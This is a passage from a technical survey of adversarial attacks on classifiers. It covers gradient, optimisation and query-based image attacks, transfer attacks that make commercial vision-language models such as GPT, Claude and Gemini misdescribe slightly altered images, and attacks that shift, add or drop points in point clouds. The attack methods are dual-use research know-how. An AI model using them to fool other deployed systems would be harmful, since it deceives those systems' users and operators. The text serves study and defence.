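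Kurakin and colleagues took many small steps instead, recalculating the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described this as projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it clips each pixel separately. If a pixel's original value is 0.500, the budget is 0.031 and the steps carry the pixel to 0.538, the projection sets it back to 0.531. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and repeat the search several times.

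Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD misses much stronger attacks by running it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many widely separated points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR-10, both collections of small images, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

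A strong attack on one network is not necessarily a strong attack on another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that examples from the iterated attack tend to transfer less well than those from one-step FGSM. Dong and colleagues addressed this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) by keeping a running total $g$ of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

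Suppose the gradient for one pixel points up for four steps and then down for one. The ordinary iterated attack lowers the pixel's value at the fifth step, but with $\mu = 1$ and gradients of similar size, the momentum attack keeps raising it. If $\mu = 0$, the two attacks are identical. Dong and colleagues reported that, as the number of steps grew, the momentum attack stayed strong on the network it was made for and still transferred to other networks.

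### Optimisation attacks

FGSM and PGD use a fixed budget. The earliest attack on deep networks instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class $t$. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues replaced that hard problem with an easier one:

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

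They solved it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, for a series of values of $c$. Since $c$ weights the penalty on the size of the change, a small $c$ permits a large change, and the closest adversarial example comes from the largest $c$ that still gives a successful attack. However, they wrote that they looked for the smallest such $c$, and Akhtar and colleagues repeat this.

DeepFool is much faster and moves an image towards the boundary of its class. It treats the boundary as flat at each step, so one step is enough in the linear example. Changing every pixel by 0.02, about five levels out of 255, brings the score to zero, and any larger change flips the answer. DeepFool therefore estimates how large a budget an attacker needs.

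Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the idea of a weighted sum but changed both the loss and the way of keeping pixels in range. Their loss compares logits:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. If the target class has a logit of 3 and the highest other logit is 5, then $f$ is 2. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ reaches zero as soon as the target's logit equals the highest other logit, and the search can then focus on shrinking the change. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the target leads by $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner found that such high-confidence examples transferred from an ordinary network to one protected by defensive distillation, a defence that their attacks broke completely.

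To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, they wrote the altered image in terms of a new variable $w$:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big), \qquad \min_w\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x')$$

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so any value of $w$ gives a valid pixel. Clipping inside the objective also gives valid pixels, but a pixel pushed past the limit can get stuck there, because small changes to it no longer affect the clipped value. Li and colleagues misstate the new variable as arctanh(δ). That would limit the change to each pixel but not the pixel itself, so a pixel at 0.9 could still rise to 1.4.

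The choice of loss mattered more than the method of keeping pixels in range. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the worst of the seven losses they tried, but in their MNIST table it succeeded every time with the change of variable, and for random targets it needed changes about 25% larger than their preferred loss did. Three losses that used the model's probabilities instead of its logits did worse, with success rates of 44–55%. When a model gives nearly all its probability to one class, small changes to the image barely affect the probability of the target class. For one loss of this kind, the average gradient was $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and $2^{-1}$ near the closest adversarial one. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on.

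This precision takes a lot of computation. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, whereas FGSM takes one. The changes they found were very small. In one extreme case, they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, give wrong answers by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

### Sparse and universal perturbations

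Sparse attacks keep the ℓ0 norm small by changing few pixels. In the linear example, changing one pixel from black to white moves the score by only 0.01, so the attacker would need to change more than 20 pixels by that much. For a network, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) estimates how much changing each pair of pixels would raise the target class's logit and lower the others. It changes the best pair and repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels.

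Su and colleagues designed an attack that changes a single pixel. It combines candidate positions and colours at random and keeps those that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. According to Akhtar and colleagues, the attack works mainly on images of 64 × 64 pixels or smaller, where one pixel is a larger share of the input.

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools the model on most images. The linear model shows why such a pattern might exist. Its best change depends only on the signs of the weights, so the same pattern lowers the score of every cat photograph. For deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the pattern from a set of training images. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they used DeepFool to find the smallest additional change that would fool the model, added it to the pattern and projected the total back within the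 budget.

In results from 2017, patterns with about 4% of the norm of a typical image fooled well-known ImageNet classifiers on roughly 80% of images. Patterns computed from only 2,000 training images fooled them on about 50%. Akhtar and colleagues note that a change of 4% is often slightly visible. The practical advantage is that the attacker can prepare the pattern before seeing the image.

### What replaces the norm budget?

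Generative attacks take time to train, but each adversarial example then needs only one pass through the trained network. Some of these attacks also limit the perturbation's norm. For example, Poursaeed and colleagues' GAP trains a network to produce perturbations and then forces them to have a fixed norm.

Song and colleagues generated new images instead of altering existing ones. They used a generative adversarial network to create pictures of a chosen class from random numbers, and searched for numbers that produced a picture the victim model misclassified. With no original image to measure distance from, they needed other limits. The generator had learned to produce realistic pictures, the search stayed within a restricted region of the random numbers, and a second classifier had to recognise the intended class. They also asked people to judge the results, which matters because the second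 classifier can make mistakes too.

Spatial attacks move pixels instead of changing their brightness. The stAdv attack gives each pixel $p$ a small displacement $v_p$, and uses gradients to find displacements that fool the model. It replaces the norm budget with a penalty on differences between neighbouring displacements:

$$\sum_{p}\;\sum_{q \,\in\, N(p)} \|v_p - v_q\|_2$$

$N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$. The penalty is zero for moving the whole picture one pixel to the left, although this can change many pixel values completely and so have a very large norm. The penalty is larger for bending a straight edge in several places, because neighbouring pixels move in different directions. Wong and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness moves and how far. On a picture with a plain background, their attack altered only the object.

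Colour attacks rely on people recognising most objects by shape. Hosseini and colleagues searched at random for changes in hue and saturation that would fool the model, but the results often looked artificial. ColorFool adjusts colour but not lightness, and limits sensitive regions to natural-looking colours. ReColorAdv instead penalises uneven colour changes.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the ℓ2 norm in the Carlini-Wagner attack with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look to a person. The resulting changes had a slightly larger ℓ2 norm than the original attack's, but people still could not see them, and they transferred better to other models. Limiting the perceived colour difference can therefore hide a change without minimising its norm. However, a success rate under a colour limit can't be compared directly with one under a displacement penalty.

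### Attacks without access to the gradient

An attacker who can't see inside the victim model can attack a substitute model and hope that the resulting images also fool the victim. The substitute can be a public network, which requires no queries to the victim, or the attacker can train one on images that the victim has labelled. In the method that Li and colleagues list as TML, the attacker then changes those images in the directions that most affect the substitute's output, uses the victim to label the new images, and trains the substitute again.

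Akhtar and colleagues give typical transfer rates of 78–88% for untargeted attacks and 32–43% for targeted ones on ImageNet classifiers up to 2021. One of several ways to improve transfer was to resize and pad the image at random before each gradient calculation, which probably helped because the perturbation could no longer depend on exact pixel positions.

If the victim returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences, as in the attack ZOO:

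$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

The attacker queries the model twice for each pixel value $i$, once with the value raised by a small amount $h$ and once with it lowered by $h$. A full gradient for the 1,000-pixel example would take 2,000 queries. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one gradient would take more than 536,000. Later attacks use fewer queries by testing random directions that change many pixels at once, or by searching only for smooth, low-frequency patterns. Akhtar and colleagues cite an average of 300–1,200 queries for one attack that limits its search to such patterns.

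Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a square region at random, changes the pixels there by the full budget, up or down, and keeps the change only if the score gets worse for the correct class. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Using the full budget makes sense because the best attack on a linear model always does so. Square Attack is part of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences.

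If the model returns only its top label, an attacker can't tell whether a small change helped unless the label changes. Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original. At each step, it tries a random sideways move followed by a small move closer, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. Li and colleagues report that the final changes to the image can be almost as small as those from white-box attacks, but the search is very slow.

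HopSkipJump makes better use of each label by repeating three steps:

1. It moves along the line between the original and the current adversarial image, halving the interval each time, until it is very close to the boundary.
2. It adds small random changes $u_1,\dots,u_B$ at that point and records $s_b = 1$ if the label is wrong and $s_b = -1$ if it is right. The average of $s_b u_b$ estimates the direction that leads away from the correct class.
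3. It takes a step in that direction, shortening the step if necessary to keep the label wrong, and starts again.

Halving the interval ten times locates the boundary to about a thousandth of the interval's original length, so a round with 100 random changes takes roughly 110 queries, plus a few to choose the step. Akhtar and colleagues show examples from two other label-only attacks that used 10,000 and 6,147 queries. More queries generally allow a less visible change to the image.

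| Attack | What the attacker must observe | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a public model | Nothing while making the example | None |
| Transfer from a trained substitute | Labels for the training images | One per labelled image |
| ZOO | Confidence scores | Two per pixel value for a full gradient |
| Square Attack | Confidence scores | One per proposed square |
| Boundary Attack | Winning label | One per proposed step |
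| HopSkipJump | Winning label | About 110 per round in the example above |

### Transfer to vision-language models

Commercial vision-language models, such as those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, take an image and a question and reply in text. Their gradients are secret, so transfer is the main way to attack them. The attacker picks a target image and makes small changes to another picture until the model describes it as if it were the target. The substitutes are public image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A typical attack solves

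$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_t)\big)$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x_t$ the target image, and the cosine measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction.

The strongest results on recent models come from M-Attack-V2, which Zhao, Li and colleagues introduced in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026). Its predecessor, M-Attack, compares a random crop of the altered picture with a random crop of the target at each step. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from successive steps had almost nothing in common, even when the crops largely overlapped. They attribute this to vision transformers, which divide a picture into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch and therefore the gradient.

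M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from several crops, and ten crops are enough for a clear improvement. If the parts of the gradients specific to each crop are unrelated, averaging ten crops cuts the variance of those parts to a tenth and keeps the part that all crops share. The attack also adds momentum, uses several encoders with different patch sizes, and replaces harsh cropping of the target with a few similar images. Success rates rose from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

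*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents VISTA, an attack that concentrates changes to an image in the regions that matter most to a vision-language model. The attacker covers random parts of the image and asks a model to describe what is left, sometimes with prompts that suggest the target. Regions that strongly affect the replies get more of the allowed change. As before, the attacker computes gradients using public encoders.

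VISTA succeeded in up to 93% of attempts across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the attacker queried only an open model. Querying the victim model itself raised the best figure to 97%. These results do not show that VISTA is stronger than M-Attack-V2, because they are maximums and VISTA's victim models are older. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of less than about 8 levels out of 255.

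Newer models have sometimes been harder to fool. The original M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o, but only 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found a similar drop with SGA, an older attack that alters both a picture and its caption before the model is asked whether they match. SGA succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% and 47% of the time on their GPT-5 counterparts. Not every recent model resists these attacks, as the 97% success rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows.

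Some attackers use diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in many small steps. AdvDiffVLM steers these steps towards the target's embedding, using several encoders at once. The diffusion model's training helps to keep the result looking natural, so the attack doesn't rely on a pixel limit alone. But Zhao and colleagues rank M-Attack, which edits pixels directly, above AdvDiffVLM.

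### Why do adversarial examples transfer?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, and so have similar boundaries between classes. A change that crosses a boundary in one network would then probably cross it in another. They tested this by giving two simpler models adversarial examples made for a deep network. When the deep network and a nearly linear model were both wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a very different, non-linear model. Both figures are well above chance, since there are nine possible wrong digits, but Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their explanation did not cover every shared mistake.

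The linear part of this account has had mixed support. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called it the generally accepted explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided networks into the regions where they are exactly linear, and found that the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a random direction does. But Carlini and Wagner had already found that the target's logit rises in nearly a straight line between a clean image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a line with many slight bends can still be almost straight. Mądry and colleagues saw adversarial changes that pointed partly against the gradient, which is harder to reconcile with the linear explanation because such changes would lower the loss in a linear model.

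In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks with different designs learn similar boundaries because they learn the same "non-robust features" from the data. These are patterns that networks learn because they help predict the class, but people don't notice them and small changes can reverse them. To test this, they altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled each image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary images far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

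Neither theory explains why a more thorough attack on one network often transfers less well. If networks shared most of their boundaries or features, a stronger attack on one should usually be stronger on the others. The crop experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that much of the gradient is specific to one network and even to one view of the image. An attack that follows the gradient closely becomes stronger against the substitute but not against the victim.

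This would explain why momentum and averaging over crops both help. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports a similar benefit from correcting for the substitute's bias, which raised success from 53% to 68% on Claude 3.5 and from 59% to 67% on GPT-4o. To count as a success, an attack only had to stop the model's caption from fitting the picture well. Differences between models still limit these corrections. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports weaker direct transfer to commercial models, which it attributes to their being less similar to the substitutes. Neither similar boundaries nor shared features can yet be used to predict how well an attack will transfer to such models.

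## How do attacks on point cloud models work?

Most attacks on point clouds adapt attacks on images. An attacker with full access to a classifier can calculate how its loss changes with each coordinate of each point, and then search for an adversarial example in much the same way as with pixels. Li and colleagues give several reasons why image attacks still need changes. Points have no fixed order, and being able to add or delete them makes the search space much larger. Systems usually sample a fixed number of points from a scan before classifying it, so the model may not receive some of the altered points. A point off the object's surface is isolated, so a person can see it and a simple filter can remove it.

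### Shifting points

The image version of FGSM changes every number by the full budget, up or down. In 3D, a point can then move only along eight diagonals, because its three coordinates must all change by the same amount. Liu and colleagues replaced the sign with the gradient itself, scaled so that the change to the whole cloud has length $\epsilon$:

$$P' = P + \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_P L}{\|\nabla_P L\|_2}$$

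$P$ is the list of all coordinates and $L$ is the loss. Points with large gradients now move further than the rest. PointNet's max-pooling makes the movement very uneven, because a point that supplies none of the maxima has a gradient of zero. Only the critical points therefore move, and some of them can end up far from the object.

On ModelNet40, a single-step attack fooled PointNet on 58.8% of the shapes it had classified correctly, and a ten-step attack fooled it on 90.1%. PointNet++ was more robust to the single-step attack (36.5%) but less robust to the ten-step one (96.4%). Li and colleagues criticise early work for testing only PointNet, which they describe as less robust than PointNet++, but these results suggest that which network is more robust depends on the attack. A 3D version of JSMA, which moves only the most influential point at each of ten steps, succeeded on 56.4% of shapes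 with PointNet and 9.8% with PointNet++. Liu and colleagues think that PointNet++ can ignore a few large movements because it groups nearby points before combining them.

A 3D version of PGD repeats the gradient step and brings the cloud back within the budget each time, using the attacker's chosen distance measure. In their 3D version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, Xiang and colleagues minimised $f(P') + \lambda\,D(P,P')$, where $f$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss with $\kappa = 0$ and $D$ is a distance. They took 25 test shapes from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 classes and tried to make PointNet classify each shape as each of the other nine classes. For each attempt, they tried ten values of $\lambda$ and kept the smallest successful change. All 2,250 attempts succeeded. The changes had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.30, which is less than 0.01 per point if spread evenly over 1,024 points in a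 ball of radius 1.

These shifted clouds rarely transferred to other models. Even counting any wrong answer as a success, the attack succeeded 3.9% of the time on PointNet++, 1.9% on DGCNN, and 5.5% on a second PointNet trained from different starting weights. Xiang and colleagues suspected that something about 3D models limits transfer. But their search also stops as soon as the target's logit matches the highest of the others, and changes that barely succeed tend to transfer poorly between image models too, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

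### Staying near the surface

The KNN attack by Tsai and colleagues adds a nearest-neighbour term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_{P'}\; f(P') + \lambda_1 D_C(P,P') + \lambda_2 D_{kNN}(P')$$

$D_C$ is the Chamfer distance and $D_{kNN}$ is the nearest-neighbour term. This second term is small when a patch of points moves together, because the points keep their spacing, and larger when a single point moves away from its neighbours.

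The attackers wanted shapes they could manufacture, so they converted altered point clouds into meshes and 3D-printed them. Li and colleagues report that the printed objects achieved targeted attacks on PointNet++. This is a harder test than editing a file, because a scanner samples new points from the object and only changes to the surface's shape carry over. Li and colleagues' table lists a 94.69% success rate for the attack but does not show how much of that comes from printed objects.

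Tsai and colleagues also object to attacks that depend on exact point positions. The surface-projection attack by Liu and colleagues changes only how densely points cover the object, so a defender can undo it by resampling the surface evenly. Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to sparse attacks. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* reports success rates above 89% on synthetic shapes and 90% on real scans while altering about 4% of the points (roughly 41 of 1,024). According to Li and colleagues, this attack's success rate drops sharply after resampling because over 95% of the points are unaltered. If an attack needs 15 particular points and the system keeps each point with a probability of one half, all 15 survive about once in 33,000 tries. Naderi and Bajić also describe attacks that move a single point, which should be even more fragile if the system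 samples a small part of a dense scan.

GeoA³ adds penalties for Chamfer distance, Hausdorff distance and the difference in local curvature to the Carlini-Wagner loss. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* presents it as a response to the outliers in earlier attacks. An extended version also penalises unevenly spaced points, so that the altered cloud describes a surface more reliably and is more likely to survive resampling.

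Other attackers restrict the direction of movement instead. If $n$ is the unit vector at right angles to the surface at some point, any shift $\delta$ of that point splits into two parts:

$$\delta = \underbrace{(\delta\cdot n)\,n}_{\text{along the normal}} + \underbrace{\delta - (\delta\cdot n)\,n}_{\text{along the tangent plane}}$$

On a flat table top, the first part raises or lowers the point and the second slides it sideways. ITA uses the first. To improve transfer, it also trains a small two-layer network to distort the altered clouds, and searches for changes that still work after the distortion. The shape-invariant attack (SI-Adv) by Huang and colleagues uses the second and moves the most sensitive points first. Sliding is harder to see on a flat surface, but on a tight curve, moving a point along the tangent plane soon takes it off the object.

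Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, returned to plain gradient steps and changed how far each point moves. Their WAAttack multiplies each point's step by a weight

$$\omega_i = \frac{\|\nabla_{p_i} L\|_2}{\max_{j,c} |\partial L/\partial p_{j,c}| + \xi}$$

where $c$ runs over the three coordinates and $\xi$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The most influential points get weights of about 1 or slightly more, and points with little influence hardly move. The attack also adjusts the step for the whole cloud. If progress is slow, it makes the next step 1.6 times as long, and if the loss goes the wrong way, it multiplies the step by 0.8.

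SubAttack builds on this by dividing the points at random into four groups, which give 15 combinations. At each iteration, it tries a step on every combination and keeps the step with the best score. The score rewards progress towards a wrong answer and penalises distortion. The table shows results against DGCNN on ModelNet40, including those for the older attacks, which Chen and colleagues also ran.

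| Attack | Success | Chamfer distance (×10⁻⁴) | ℓ2 norm | Seconds per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 100% | 22.96 | 1.39 | 74.7 |
| GeoA³ | 100% | 10.60 | 2.20 | 83.7 |
| SI-Adv | 100% | 14.91 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| WAAttack | 99.7% | 3.20 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| SubAttack | 100% | 2.89 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

Nearly every attempt succeeds, so the size of the change now distinguishes these attacks better than the success rate does. The ranking depends on how the change is measured. GeoA³ has a smaller Chamfer distance than SI-Adv but twice the ℓ2 norm. This can happen when a point moves to where its neighbour used to be, which adds almost nothing to the Chamfer distance but counts in full towards the ℓ2 norm.

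WAAttack and SubAttack do well on both. Small differences between them may not be reliable, because a second table by Chen and colleagues gives SubAttack a Chamfer distance of 2.10 and a success rate of 99.4% for what seems to be the same setting. Using more groups reduces the distortion further, but computing time soon grows. Eight groups have 255 combinations, and the time per cloud rose from 2.0 to 13.8 seconds.

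### Adding points

An added point can go anywhere in space, so trying every position is impractical. Xiang and colleagues started each new point at the position of a critical point, where it changes nothing, and then moved it with gradients. They counted only the points that moved more than 0.01. All the targeted attacks on PointNet succeeded, with an average of 88 added points under a Hausdorff penalty and 51 under a Chamfer penalty. Hausdorff distance depends on the point farthest from the original cloud, so penalising it leads to many small departures, whereas Chamfer distance is an average over the cloud and allows a few obvious outliers.

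Scattered points look like noise, and Xiang and colleagues admitted that they did not know how anyone would create them in the real world. They therefore tried compact clusters as well. To find promising places, they took eight objects of the target class, collected the 32 most important critical points of each, and used a clustering algorithm to find where these points crowd together. They started up to three clusters there, with 32 points each, and solved

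$$\min\; f(P') + \lambda \sum_i \big(D_{far}(S_i) + \mu\, D_C(P,S_i)\big)$$

$S_i$ is a cluster and $D_{far}$ is the distance between its two most distant points, so the penalty favours small clusters close to the object. An attack meant to make PointNet classify a bottle as a chair in effect adds the parts that PointNet relies on to recognise a chair.

One cluster was enough in 78.8% of attempts, two in 98.2% and three in 99.3%. A single cluster had to be large, with an average width of 0.54 in a ball 2 units across, but with three the average width fell to 0.18. In another version, the attackers added slightly altered miniature aeroplanes of 64 points each, to represent small drones hovering around the object. One aeroplane succeeded in 54.6% of attempts, two in 93.8% and three in 97.3%, so the paper's claim of more than 99% for all its targeted attacks is too strong.

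Clusters transferred better than shifted points. Three clusters fooled the retrained PointNet 48.3% of the time, compared with 5.5% for shifted points, perhaps because the clusters resemble features that any PointNet learns for the target class. But their success rates against PointNet++ (8.9%) and DGCNN (16.9%) were low.

In the adversarial sticks attack, Liu, Yu and Su attach four sticks to the object and search for the best position for both ends of each stick. The angle of a stick is hard to optimise directly, so they let the ends move freely and project them back to valid positions.

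### Dropping points

PointNet's max-pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature, so the network can tolerate missing points, but an attacker can change the pooled result by deleting the points that supply those values. Suppose a cloud has three points and the network calculates two features for each: (5, 1) for point A, (2, 4) for B and (3, 3) for C. Max-pooling gives (5, 4). Deleting C changes nothing, since it supplies neither maximum. Deleting A instead changes the result to (3, 4), and C becomes critical because it now supplies the first maximum. An attacker who deletes points in several rounds therefore needs to recalculate which points are critical after each round.

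Gradients can't measure the effect of a deletion directly, because a point is either present or absent. Zheng and colleagues got around this by imagining that the point slides towards the centre of the cloud, where it no longer helps to describe the surface. If point $i$ is at distance $r_i$ from the centre, sliding it all the way in changes the loss by approximately

$$-\,r_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}$$

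The points with the highest scores are the best ones to drop. A map of these scores over the object is called a saliency map. Drop100 and Drop200, the two versions other researchers use most, delete 100 and 200 points, or about 10% and 20% of a 1,024-point cloud.

Yang and colleagues designed a similar attack for PointNet. It multiplies each point's features before max-pooling by the gradient of the correct class's score, and repeatedly removes the point with the highest product.

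Li and colleagues' table lists a success rate of only 40% for Zheng and colleagues' point-dropping attack, far below the rates for attacks that shift or add points. The rate is low even though the attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong label counts as a success. However, the remaining points are all genuine measurements of the object, so a filter has no outliers to find. A cloud with missing parts also looks like an ordinary scan of a partly hidden object.

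### Rotations and frequencies

A rotation keeps the distance between every pair of points the same, yet it can move points a long way. Li and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind. TSI searches for a rotation without gradients, using Thompson sampling, a method that tries options more often if they have worked well before. It succeeded 95% of the time. CTRI, a targeted attack with a 98% success rate, uses gradients to find a matrix $A$ that is close to a rotation. It looks for the smallest $\delta$ for which

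$$(1-\delta)\|x\|^2 \le \|Ax\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|x\|^2$$

An exact rotation has $\delta = 0$, so $\delta$ measures how much the attack stretches or squashes the object. People have little trouble recognising a tilted chair. Objects in the aligned version of ModelNet40 share a standard orientation, so some of the models' weakness to rotation probably comes from the lack of tilted examples in training.

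Some attackers work with frequencies. For images, low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Points have no grid, so attackers first build a graph that joins each point to its neighbours. Let $W$ be the matrix of links and $D$ the diagonal matrix with the number of links of each point. The eigenvectors of $D - W$, which form the columns of a matrix $U$, are patterns over the points that range from very smooth to rapidly varying. The graph Fourier transform and its inverse are

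$$\hat{P} = U^{\top}P, \qquad P = U\hat{P}$$

The attacker changes some rows of $\hat{P}$ and converts the result back into points. Changes to the smooth patterns bend or stretch the whole object, while changes to the rapidly varying ones roughen its surface.

Attackers choose different frequencies to change because they have different goals. AOF concentrates on low frequencies to improve transfer between classifiers, on the reasoning that all classifiers rely on the object's general shape. Naderi and Bajić describe another attack that limits low-frequency changes, because its designers found that they deform the object too visibly, and puts the remaining changes in high frequencies.

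### Generating and deforming shapes

In AdvPC, an early attempt to make shifted points transfer, Hamdi and colleagues weighted the loss before and after an autoencoder $G$ rebuilds the cloud:

$$\min_{\Delta}\; (1-\gamma)\, f(P+\Delta) + \gamma\, f\big(G(P+\Delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

An autoencoder trained on ordinary shapes tends to discard unusual details, so a change that survives its reconstruction probably affects more general features of the object. The best success rate in Li and colleagues' table is 64.4%. According to the survey, AdvPC also remained more effective against several defences than the attacks by Xiang and colleagues and by Tsai and colleagues.

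LG-GAN trains a network to produce the altered cloud directly. The network extracts features from the original at several levels, mixes in a code for the target label, and builds a new cloud. During training, one loss rewards clouds that the attacked model assigns the target label, another keeps the points close to the original, and a third comes from a second network that is trained to distinguish altered clouds from real ones. Li and colleagues list a success rate of 97%.

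Lee and colleagues' ShapeAdv searches for changes to an autoencoder's short latent code. Two clouds with similar codes can still look very different, so a second version limits the Chamfer distance between the original and altered clouds. A third version keeps the result close to an average of similar objects from the same class. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) also adds noise to a latent code, to produce fewer outliers.

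*Generating Unrestricted 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that creates a point cloud from random noise and a target label instead of modifying an existing cloud. It is trained so that the victim model assigns that wrong label while an auxiliary classifier still recognises the intended object. Two more losses discourage outliers and uneven spacing. The resulting cloud is adversarial only if people also recognise the intended object.

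A cage gives the attacker a simpler way to deform an object smoothly. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, enclose the cloud in a coarse mesh with vertices $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and write every point as a weighted average of them:

$$p_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_{i,j}\,c_j, \qquad \lambda_{i,j}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_{i,j} = 1$$

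If a point has a weight of 0.5 for one cage vertex and that vertex moves by 0.1, the point moves by 0.05 in the same direction. Nearby points have similar weights, so they move together. To build the cage, the method starts with a sphere, subdivides it where the object is dense or strongly curved, and then fits it to the object. It then uses gradients to move the vertices instead of the points, and the objective again combines a misclassification loss with a distance penalty.

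In the ModelNet40 tests, CageAttack fooled all six classifiers 100% of the time when it had full access to them. Attacks differed more in how well they transferred. This table shows how often untargeted attacks made for PointNet also fooled other models.

| Attack | DGCNN | PointNet++ | PointMLP | PCT | Mamba3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 20% | 14% | 14% | 26% | 24% |
| GeoA³ | 22% | 14% | 11% | 23% | 13% |
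| SI-Adv | 32% | 22% | 11% | 34% | 38% |
| Mani-ADV | 62% | 65% | 59% | 40% | 68% |
| CageAttack | 69% | 66% | 21% | 44% | 55% |

Mani-ADV also deforms whole shapes by stretching a flat sheet that an autoencoder maps onto the object's surface. It transferred better than CageAttack to two of the five models, but its distortions were more obvious. Tang and colleagues asked ten people to pick the most plausible result from five attacks for each of 100 samples. The participants chose CageAttack 64.0% of the time and Mani-ADV 9.3%. KNN and GeoA³ were not among the options. The researchers also printed and rescanned a few objects. Some still fooled PointNet, but the researchers report no success rate.

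The table suggests that much of the poor transfer in early work came from the type of change made to the object, not only from the models. Small movements of individual points exploit details of one network, while bending the whole object changes features that many networks use. However, a person may notice the bend, or even agree with the network that the object now looks like something else.

### Changing the topology

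*Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) targets a different property of shapes, the number of separate parts, loops and enclosed cavities they have. Points alone have no loops, so the method uses persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point. As the balls grow, they merge into larger pieces, rings of them close into loops, and the loops eventually fill in. The method records the ball size $b$ at which each feature appears and the size $d$ at which it disappears. Features with a long lifetime $d-b$, such as the hole in a mug's handle, usually belong to the object, while short-lived ones tend to come from gaps between samples.

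A small network converts these pairs into a list of numbers $\phi(P)$, through which gradients can pass back to the points. The attack then minimises

$$10\,L_{cls} + 0.001\,L_{PH} + 5\,L_{geom}$$

$L_{cls}$ is the Carlini-Wagner loss, and $L_{geom}$ penalises visible changes to the surface. $L_{PH}$, the topological part, combines the squared difference between $\phi$ for the altered and original clouds with a term that first shortens long lifetimes and later lengthens them. After each step, the method removes any movement along the normal and limits each point's shift to 0.55.

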